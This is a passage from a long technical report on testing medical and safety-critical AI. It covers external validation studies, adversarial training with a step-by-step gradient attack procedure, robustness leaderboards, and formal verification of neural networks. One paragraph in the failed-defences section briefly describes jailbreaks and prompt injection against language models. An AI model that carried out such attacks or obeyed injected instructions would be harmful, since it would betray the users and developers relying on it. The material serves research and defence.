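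The study used research models from 2018. A later review, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu and colleagues, 2022), covered 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Of these, 70 did at least slightly worse on that data, and 21 scored at least 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital could not tell from the developer's own test which algorithms would have such large drops.

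### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic Systems built a model that warns of sepsis into its record-keeping software, which many US hospitals use. Hospitals began using the model without FDA review. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

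Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but only a third of the 2,552 with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had often already recognised it, and the model identified only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

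A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), examined 77,582 hospital stays and found one likely cause: the model was partly detecting doctors' response to sepsis, much as the pneumonia network detected the hospital. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to roughly chance when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on suspected sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture.

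Epic revised the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and was recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result in Michigan is weaker evidence about the version in Ohio. Results for the original model also can't establish how well the revised one performs.

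Regulators have not decided who should check such models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

A weak predictor can still be useful if the staff respond to it well. In a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 patients to ordinary care or to care in which doctors and a pharmacist saw warnings from Epic's model. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without, and patients in the warning group spent more days alive and out of hospital. One small trial at one hospital is limited evidence, but nobody could have predicted this result from the model's AUC, because the result depended on what the pharmacist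 did.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had performed about as well as specialists on collections of retinal photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 Thai clinics where nurses used the system.

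The system refused to grade photographs of poor quality, a sensible precaution against unfamiliar inputs. It rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken, which made the photographs worse. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. The clinics had to upload each photograph for analysis, so slow internet connections lengthened the queue. Some nurses, expecting needless referrals, discouraged patients from taking part.

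Accuracy on the photographs that the system accepted would not show any of this. In these clinics each refusal burdened the patient, even though refusing to answer may count as the safe outcome in a safety argument. A screening programme has to include refusals when it measures performance, and to test the system in rooms like those where nurses will use it.

The system's later record is better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for specialists who reviewed the photographs, and had about the same rate of false alarms. In India, where clinics had screened more than 600,000 patients with the system by 2023, Brant and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of 4,537 and found that it had caught 97% of the most severe cases. Auditing a random sample of patients shows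 how well the device currently works at the sites that use it, and costs far less than having specialists check everyone.

### Recalls and the evidence behind them

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked at 950 devices the FDA authorised by November 2024. Companies had issued 182 recalls affecting 60 of these devices, about 6%. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, more than any other cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

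The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed problems that ordinary use soon exposed. They don't show how often AI models fail. A recall may only require a software correction, and the fault may be in a part of the device that doesn't use AI. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. If a model becomes slightly worse at finding tumours in scans from one machine, each missed tumour looks like an ordinary oversight, and nobody may report it.

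Another 2025 review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues), examined the public summaries for 691 devices. Nearly half of the summaries omitted the study design, and more than 95% had no demographic information about the patients. Only six devices had reported data from a randomised trial. Companies may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain, but a hospital choosing a device has only the public version, so it often can't tell whether the test patients resembled its own.

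### The Swedish mammography trial

Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the final results of a much stronger kind of study in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

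Radiologists working with the software found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and raised no more false alarms. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the software reduced the number of readings by 44%. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. This rate was 12% lower with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

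That difference could easily be due to chance. Each group had fewer than 100 interval cancers, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more with the software. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that screening with the software was not unacceptably worse by this measure. It did not show that the software prevents interval cancers, and it was not designed to measure deaths.

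A robustness test could not have produced these findings, because it runs a model on images with known answers, and some cancers become known only when a woman develops symptoms months later. A test of the model alone also can't show whether radiologists ignore good warnings or trust bad ones. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference too large to be chance must come from how radiologists read the mammograms. A hospital that compared its results before and after buying the software would not know whether a new scanner or a change in its patients had caused the difference.

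The trial's result is an average for the conditions in which it took place. The trial used one software product, mammography machines from one manufacturer and experienced radiologists at four sites in the same part of Sweden. The result could differ in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, or where the machines produce different images. The 53,000 women in the software group were also too few to reliably reveal very rare failures. A fault that affects one woman in 100,000 had only about a 40% chance of occurring even once among them.

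Another limit is time. Women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026, by which time a supplier could have replaced the software several times. Radiologists who rely on the software for years may also lose some of their skill at reading mammograms without it. Nobody can run a four-year trial for every new version and every brand of machine. Before introducing the software, a hospital elsewhere could run it on its own past mammograms, without showing radiologists the results, and compare its performance across machines and patient groups. Afterwards, the hospital could track interval cancers and have specialists recheck a random sample of mammograms each year. These checks are weaker evidence of benefit than a randomised trial, but they cover the hospital's own patients and the version it uses.

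## Training models against worst-case inputs

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way of making a model resist attack. Developers alter each training image to make the model's error as large as they can, then train the model on the altered image. The FDA suggests it to device makers as a protection against evasion.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm tries to reduce the worst-case error over a perturbation set S. S contains too many changes to try them all, so the algorithm uses the gradient to search for a damaging one. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each adjustable value increases. Ordinary training computes the gradient for the model's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. This search, called an attack, keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient for the image's pixels and changes them to raise the loss.

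*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to do adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frog, horse and truck. Every pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the perturbations in S can change each value by up to 8 levels.

1. Start with a random change from within S.
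2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value in the altered image.
3. Move each value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into S, so that any value more than 8 levels from its original returns to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the final altered image, then continue with new images.

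Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which d is the change so far and α is the step size:

new d = proj_S( d + α · sign(gradient of loss(f(x+d), y)) )

A colour value might start 3 levels above its original. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the change grows to 5, then 7, then 9, and the projection cuts it to 8. If the gradient later reverses because the rest of the picture has changed, the change drops to 6. The fast gradient sign method instead takes a single step of 8 levels, which needs less computation. Several small steps usually raise the loss more than one large one, because the gradient describes the loss only near the current image.

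An ordinary training update needs one forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each attack step needs the same two passes, so ten attack steps and the final update take about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary update.

A more detailed count gives a slightly lower figure. A backward pass for the parameters takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so an ordinary update takes the equivalent of three forward passes. A backward pass for the image alone takes only about as much as one forward pass, so an attack step takes the equivalent of two. Ten attack steps and an update then take the equivalent of 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times as much compute as an ordinary update. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27, or nine times as much, because their loss function also compares the model's outputs on the original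 and altered images.

The best models also need far more images. Two hundred passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images add up to 10 million, while Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million, mostly synthetic, for their best model. With nine times the computation per image, training a network of the same size takes 450 times as much computation in total. This is consistent with *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023), which estimates an increase of 100 to more than 1,000 times. According to *Generalist++* (2025), the computation required has limited adversarial training on large collections of images. An applicant who had to repeat the training several times, as EASA's analysis of training stability requires, would need that much computation for each run.

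### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change in S. Calculating it exactly for a large network takes too long, so researchers attack the model and measure the share of images on which every attack fails. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. A measured robust accuracy of 70% means that the model fails on at least 30% of the test images.

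The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are refined versions of the gradient attack described above. The third searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign an image to another class. The fourth adds random square patches, without using gradients, and keeps those that worsen the model's output. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic checks that each attack has run long enough.

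RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack and accepts results from attacks that researchers tailor to a particular model. The table shows RobustBench's leading models next to the best ordinary accuracy of any model, taken from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Test | Largest change per colour value | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
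|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 levels | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 levels | 42.7% | 75.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 levels | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet figure comes from AutoAttack alone and may be too high. The top ImageNet model uses a technique called MeanSparse. On CIFAR-10, a model using the same technique scored 75.3% until a tailored attack reduced its score to 73.1%, according to RobustBench, dropping it below the model of Bartoldson and colleagues.

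An ordinarily trained network in the same CIFAR-10 list has a robust accuracy of zero, and an adversarially trained model from 2018 has 44%. Models have improved since then, but progress has slowed, and Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024. The top model still fails under attack on at least a quarter of CIFAR-10's images. A safety assessor could not use such a figure to show that a system meets a permitted failure rate of one in 100,000.

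### The cost in ordinary accuracy

How much accuracy a robust model loses on unattacked images depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. The top robust model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list is about one point less accurate than the list's ordinary network, which gets 94.8% right but is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The robust model is nearly six points less accurate than the best ordinary model and makes about 13 times as many mistakes.

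Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were less accurate, by between 3.5 percentage points on the easiest test and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two of the models matched for design did better than the ordinary ones, each by less than half a point.

The toy runway classifier described earlier shows how such a loss can arise. Its high accuracy depends on thousands of faint clues that an attacker can reverse, so a robust model has to give those up and rely on clues too strong to reverse, such as the edges of the runway. Raff and colleagues explain the loss similarly. Researchers disagree about whether it is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis for the view that it is inherent, and other work for the view that better definitions or training can remove it. Recent models lose less accuracy than early ones, but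 on all four of Bunzel's tests even the most robust model is still at least four points less accurate than the best ordinary model of its time.

### Whether larger models would close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 models and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the model and the number and quality of its training images. According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the computation used to train it. With a better balance between the two, the group matched its result using 20% less computation. With more computation, they beat the record by three percentage points.

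The formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however large the model and its training set become. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Training the record model took just over 10²¹ operations.

To find out why the limit is 90%, the researchers examined the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them, and on this basis the team judged 727 invalid. In these images, the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else, so the original label was no longer right. Assuming people would also recognise every image the model got right, they would average 90.5% on the whole test. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7%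 to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%.

The test therefore exaggerates the gap between networks and people, but a difference of 17 points remains. The human figure is rough because it comes from three people who worked on the project. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered human scores further.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the gap. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Natural photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the set of images that an ordinary network confidently calls cats extends in about 3,060 dimensions and includes many that look like noise to a person. Because this set extends in almost every direction, it passes close to almost every point, and a small change to a photograph of a dog can make the network call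 it a cat.

Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and the mathematical argument for a causal link uses simple ellipsoids instead of real networks' regions. But the pattern would explain why progress has been slow, because even the most robust networks have regions with far too many dimensions.

### Defences that failed under better tests

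Many published defences turned out to block particular attacks without making the model robust. Suppose a developer rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the network. A tiny change to a value usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress. Larger changes within S can still fool the model, and an attacker can find them by applying the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass.

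In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven depended on gradients that were misleading or useless to an attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Researchers responded by testing their defences against attacks tailored to them, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, most of which had been developed by researchers who tried to test them this way.

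*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost every robustness figure it was used to recheck. The bottom three defences on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list date from 2019 and 2020 and have robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and zero. Two of them had appeared at major conferences. Adversarial training has held up better under rechecking than most alternatives.

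A developer's robustness figure partly measures how hard the developer tried to break the model. Regulators and military testers would get much stronger evidence from a separate team with full access to the model and time to design its own attacks. The US military's test manual gives testers access to developers' models but does not require attacks tailored to them.

Defences for language models face a similar problem, with no agreed perturbation set. An attacker can write any text and is not limited to small changes. In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that the model does something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) observe that even the most advanced models remain vulnerable to both, despite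 concerted efforts to protect them. In their experiments, larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had received explicit safety training. Salvatore and colleagues warn that making models behave well on every possible text may be even harder than the unsolved problem with images.

### Why robustness to pixel changes carries over poorly

Like the snow on the runway in the earlier example, most outdoor problems change an image far more than a limit of 8 levels allows. A cloud may darken a whole runway by 30 levels, a sticker may change some colour values by 200, and raindrops on a lens bend and blur the picture.

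Resistance to one perturbation set doesn't guarantee resistance to another. A second CIFAR-10 test limits the total size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5 on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker can spread this over all 3,072 colour values at about 2 levels each, or use it all to change one value by 127 levels, which exceeds the first test's 8-level limit. But the first test allows an attacker to change every value by 8 levels, which gives a total of 1.74, more than three times the second test's limit, so neither set contains the other.

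Models can be trained against both kinds of change, but the gains are modest. *Generalist++* describes a method that combines models trained for different goals. Compared with standard adversarial training, the method raised one ImageNet network's accuracy against both kinds of change by 0.95 percentage points and its ordinary accuracy by 0.24 points.

Tests with more visible changes also give mixed results. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers six kinds of change, including masks over parts of the image, inserted objects, common forms of damage such as blur, and changes of artistic style. Additional adversarial training made networks more robust to changes in structure but not to changes in colour, which a runway camera encounters every evening.

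Robust models still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that made pairs of robust ImageNet models disagree. For example, one model might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. The four models agreed with people about 50% of the time, but the design guarantees that average because exactly one model in each pair matches each person's choice.

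The result for 17 other robust models is more informative because they were not used to create the pictures. These models agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. High robust accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model recognises objects the way a person does. Because the pictures are artificial and deliberately difficult, the figures don't measure how often robust models misread normal scenes.

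### Experiments with robots

The trade-off matters in robotics because lost accuracy can cause a crash. In 2021 Lechner and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was not ready for robot learning, since it made robots perform worse overall. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested 456 models on three tasks to check whether newer techniques had changed this.

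In the first task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. The researchers trained the networks on summer and winter drives, with attacks of up to 8 levels. They ran each network 400 times, half in summer and winter and half in autumn and at night, and counted how often the car left the road. Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. None of the networks trained against the larger attacks could drive safely even in those familiar conditions.

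No adversarially trained network could handle the distribution shift to autumn or to night. In autumn especially, these networks drove much worse than ordinarily trained ones. An engineer who used adversarial training to protect a car against attack could therefore make the car more dangerous when the season changed.

In the second task, a network recognised three hand gestures that controlled a robot. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on newly collected images but accuracy under attack on images held back from the original collection, so accuracy under attack can be the higher of the two. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

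| Network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under 8-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million parameters) | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Against 4-level attacks | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small (22 million parameters) | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large (304 million parameters) | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Against 8-level attacks, with disturbed parameters | 88.9% | 89.7% |

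After training against 8-level attacks, some of the larger ResNets did much worse, scoring about 42% on new images. A robot would score roughly the same by always answering "idle", the most common gesture.

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss in ordinary accuracy still outweighed the improvement from the newer techniques by a factor of about ten. The last row of the table is more encouraging. Compared with the best ordinary network, the network in that row loses about five points of accuracy on new images and gains almost 89 under attack. The researchers trained it with a technique that also disturbs the network's own parameters. However, a small robot might struggle to run such a large network. The attack was also weaker than AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy is probably lower.

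In the third task, a network chose one of seven movements from a laser scan. The researchers used a training method that proves the robot will never drive forward when the scan shows an obstacle ahead. Earlier trials with a physical robot had suggested the robot needed accuracy above 80%. Ordinary training reached about 85%, but the best network with the mildest guarantee reached only 78.7%. With the strictest guarantee, accuracy fell to about 53%.

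### Who needs a robust model

Some security researchers doubt that most organisations need adversarial training. Apruzzese and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, found that real attackers use simple means. For example, Raff and colleagues note that a criminal can hide malware from a detector with standard tools that compress or disguise the program, and that someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record more easily than the pixels of a scan.

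Companies have shown little interest in building robust models. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six companies were ready to assign staff to the work. The survey is small and old, and a company's lack of preparation doesn't show that it faces no threat.

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Raff and colleagues argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for robust models. The preprint contains a simple cost calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that attacks on the robust model add no errors, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worthwhile only if

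z < A · p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Including the cost of training would make this condition stricter.

Real robust models do not stop every attack. If every attack on the best ordinary model succeeds, the leading robust model on CIFAR-10 makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. Few companies face attacks at that rate. But if an error caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model does less harm overall once attacks exceed about one input in 1,300. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how much harm an attack could do, and an attack on an aircraft or a weapon might kill many people.

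Raff and colleagues recommend looking first for cheaper protection outside the model. An organisation can require users to register, limit what the model decides, add rules written by people, and check a random sample of predictions by hand. In one of their eight case studies, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to fool a Chinese government facial recognition system, then collected $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that requiring people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key would have been a better solution than making the face recogniser more robust.

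In another case, researchers worked out how the antivirus company Cylance's detector recognised harmless programs, and found that adding text from those programs to malware made it look harmless to the detector. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences in this case, because anyone could buy the product and study it. An army faces a similar problem when an enemy captures a drone that has the model on board.

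Military users have a stronger objection to the cost calculation because it treats p as a fixed number. As in the earlier example of decoys, p can rise sharply once an enemy finds a weakness, so the rate of attacks in peacetime is a poor guide to the rate in war. The evidence for this danger is still limited. The US research agency DARPA describes such attacks as unproven in operational settings, but militaries that wait for proof would have to collect it in combat.

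Raff and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend robust models, together with a risk assessment and protection outside the model, for three groups:

- organisations that offer attackers a large reward, such as banks;
- suppliers whose models become part of other companies' products;
- governments and their suppliers, who may face hostile states with the resources to try many kinds of attack at once.

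They expect the list to grow, because attacking the model may become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security. In the 2025 version, they also ask researchers to design benchmarks with more realistic threat models. Such a benchmark for a military target detector would have to include camouflage nets, fresh paint and decoys in its perturbation set.

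## Proving properties of a neural network

When every attack on a model fails, a stronger attack may still succeed. Formal verification can rule this out for a chosen set of inputs. An engineer specifies a region X of inputs and a condition P on the output, and a verification tool tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

For example, the region X might contain every image within two brightness levels of one photograph of a runway, and the condition P might require the model to report a runway. The tool may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output violates P), or run out of time and leave the question open. A proof for a region like this one is called a certificate, and it guarantees that no attack within the region can change the answer, including attacks not yet invented.

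### A proof by hand

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the neurons that replace a negative sum with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A very small network might have two inputs, a and b, and two of these units:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose a and b each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and an engineer needs to prove that y never exceeds 0.3. Testing cannot prove it, because a and b can take infinitely many values.

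Interval arithmetic replaces each number with its possible range and passes the ranges through the network. Both a − b and b − a lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.2, which gives y ≤ 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 0.3. It allows both ReLUs to output 0.2 at once, which is impossible because a − b and b − a cannot both be positive.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the impossible combination. If a ≥ b, then ReLU(b − a) is 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 0.2. If a < b, then ReLU(a − b) is 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 0.2. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 0.2 and the condition holds.

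### Why the number of cases explodes

A ReLU is undecided if its input is positive at some points in the region and negative at others. Once a tool fixes the sign of every undecided unit's input, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But k undecided units can produce up to 2^k cases, which is about a million for 20 units and 2×10⁹⁰ for 300. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

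In practice, branch-and-bound tools avoid checking most of the cases. They first compute a bound for the whole region. If the bound doesn't prove the condition, they pick an undecided unit, split the problem in two according to that unit's sign, and compute a new bound for each half. They split a half again only if that half's bound is still too loose. If one half passes immediately after every split, 20 splits leave 21 cases to check instead of about a million.

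Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include a description of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, by its developers at the University of Illinois. Where interval arithmetic keeps only a range for each unit, α,β-CROWN keeps linear formulas that record how the unit depends on the inputs. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. In the small network, this gives

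ReLU(a − b) ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 0.1

ReLU(b − a) ≤ 0.5(b − a) + 0.1

Adding the two lines cancels a and b, leaving y ≤ 0.2. This is the exact maximum, and the tool found it without splitting.

The tool also needs a line below each ReLU, which can have any slope between 0 and 1. The α in its name refers to adjusting these slopes to tighten the final bound. The β refers to a way of using the condition set by each split, such as "this unit is active", when computing the next bound. A graphics processor (GPU) speeds up these calculations.

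### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research grew out of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones that MLEAP also studied. Its table of advice on avoiding other aircraft was too large for avionics hardware, so researchers trained a set of neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

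The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advice. The last two determine which of 45 networks is used, one for each combination of nine possible times and five possible previous pieces of advice. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has 300 ReLUs in six layers, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

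Because the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can write down what the networks should do. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Another condition requires a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. These conditions cover wide ranges of distances, angles and speeds.

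The Reluplex tool extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. Simplex starts from values that may break some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex treats the link between a ReLU's input and output as another constraint that it can leave broken for a while and repair later. It splits a unit into two cases only when it has to, and many units never need splitting. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, for example those with 10 to 20 hidden units.

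The standard test has ten conditions. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Early tools took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN found many of the proofs in about two seconds. The condition holds in 139 problems and fails in 47. For each failure, the tool gives the exact positions and speeds at which the network breaks the condition, so engineers can judge how serious the failure is.

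### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. By 2026 the contest had grown to 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

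α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sentences for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
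| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | About 6 minutes on average | 62 of 62 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Classifying ImageNet images with VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

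The 94% success rate is a poor guide to how often verification would succeed on a new network. Nearly a third of the problems come from the sentence benchmark, whose tiny network makes them easier to verify. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, however, lowers the rate because it excludes images that a basic method could already verify.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. The transformer problems allow every colour value to change by one level, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

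Collins Aerospace contributed the benchmark on aircraft parts, and seven tools solved all of it. Its conditions include robustness to sensor changes and a requirement that a part's estimated life move in the right direction as certain readings change. The tools proved 45 conditions and refuted 17. They did much worse on three networks that recognise traffic signs. That benchmark also has 45 conditions, which allow changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels. No tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

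Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose. In certified training, they pass intervals through the network, as in the example above, and adjust the parameters to lower the largest loss that the intervals allow. One benchmark uses CIFAR-10 networks from a leading method of this kind. For changes of up to 8 levels, the better network classifies 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify 35.5%. The leading adversarially trained model scores 93.7% on unaltered images and 73.7% on altered ones, but the second figure is not proven. Developers who want proofs therefore have to give up a lot of accuracy.

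Verification is also slow. In a test by this benchmark's creator, α,β-CROWN reached the 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 problems from six such networks, running for nearly five weeks in total on those 2,994 without an answer.

### Writing a condition for a camera image

For the runway camera, the condition should be "if the image contains a runway, report one", but nobody can define "contains a runway" in terms of pixels. Most image benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled and requiring the network to give the same answer for images with nearly the same pixel values. This gives no assurance about images of a new airport.

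One alternative is to model the camera with a second network, a generator, that turns a few numbers describing a scene into an image. Engineers connect it to the network they want to check and verify the two as one. The combined network's inputs are quantities such as distance, so engineers can write the condition in those terms.

In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator network produces an image from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image, and the condition to be proved is that the estimate is close to the true distance. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the condition in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12, on networks of up to 68 million parameters. Networks this large are manageable here because there are only five inputs.

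Another benchmark models an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings. Nine tools proved in 59 of 60 problems that the network's output stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula, and found a counterexample in the remaining problem. Where the proof holds, engineers can analyse the formula and its margin instead of the network.

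The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If its training data included no wet runways, the proofs don't cover them. The generator may also draw a vehicle at 20 metres when the input was 30, so a counterexample may reveal a fault in the generator instead of the network under test. Engineers still need real images to show that the generator matches the camera.

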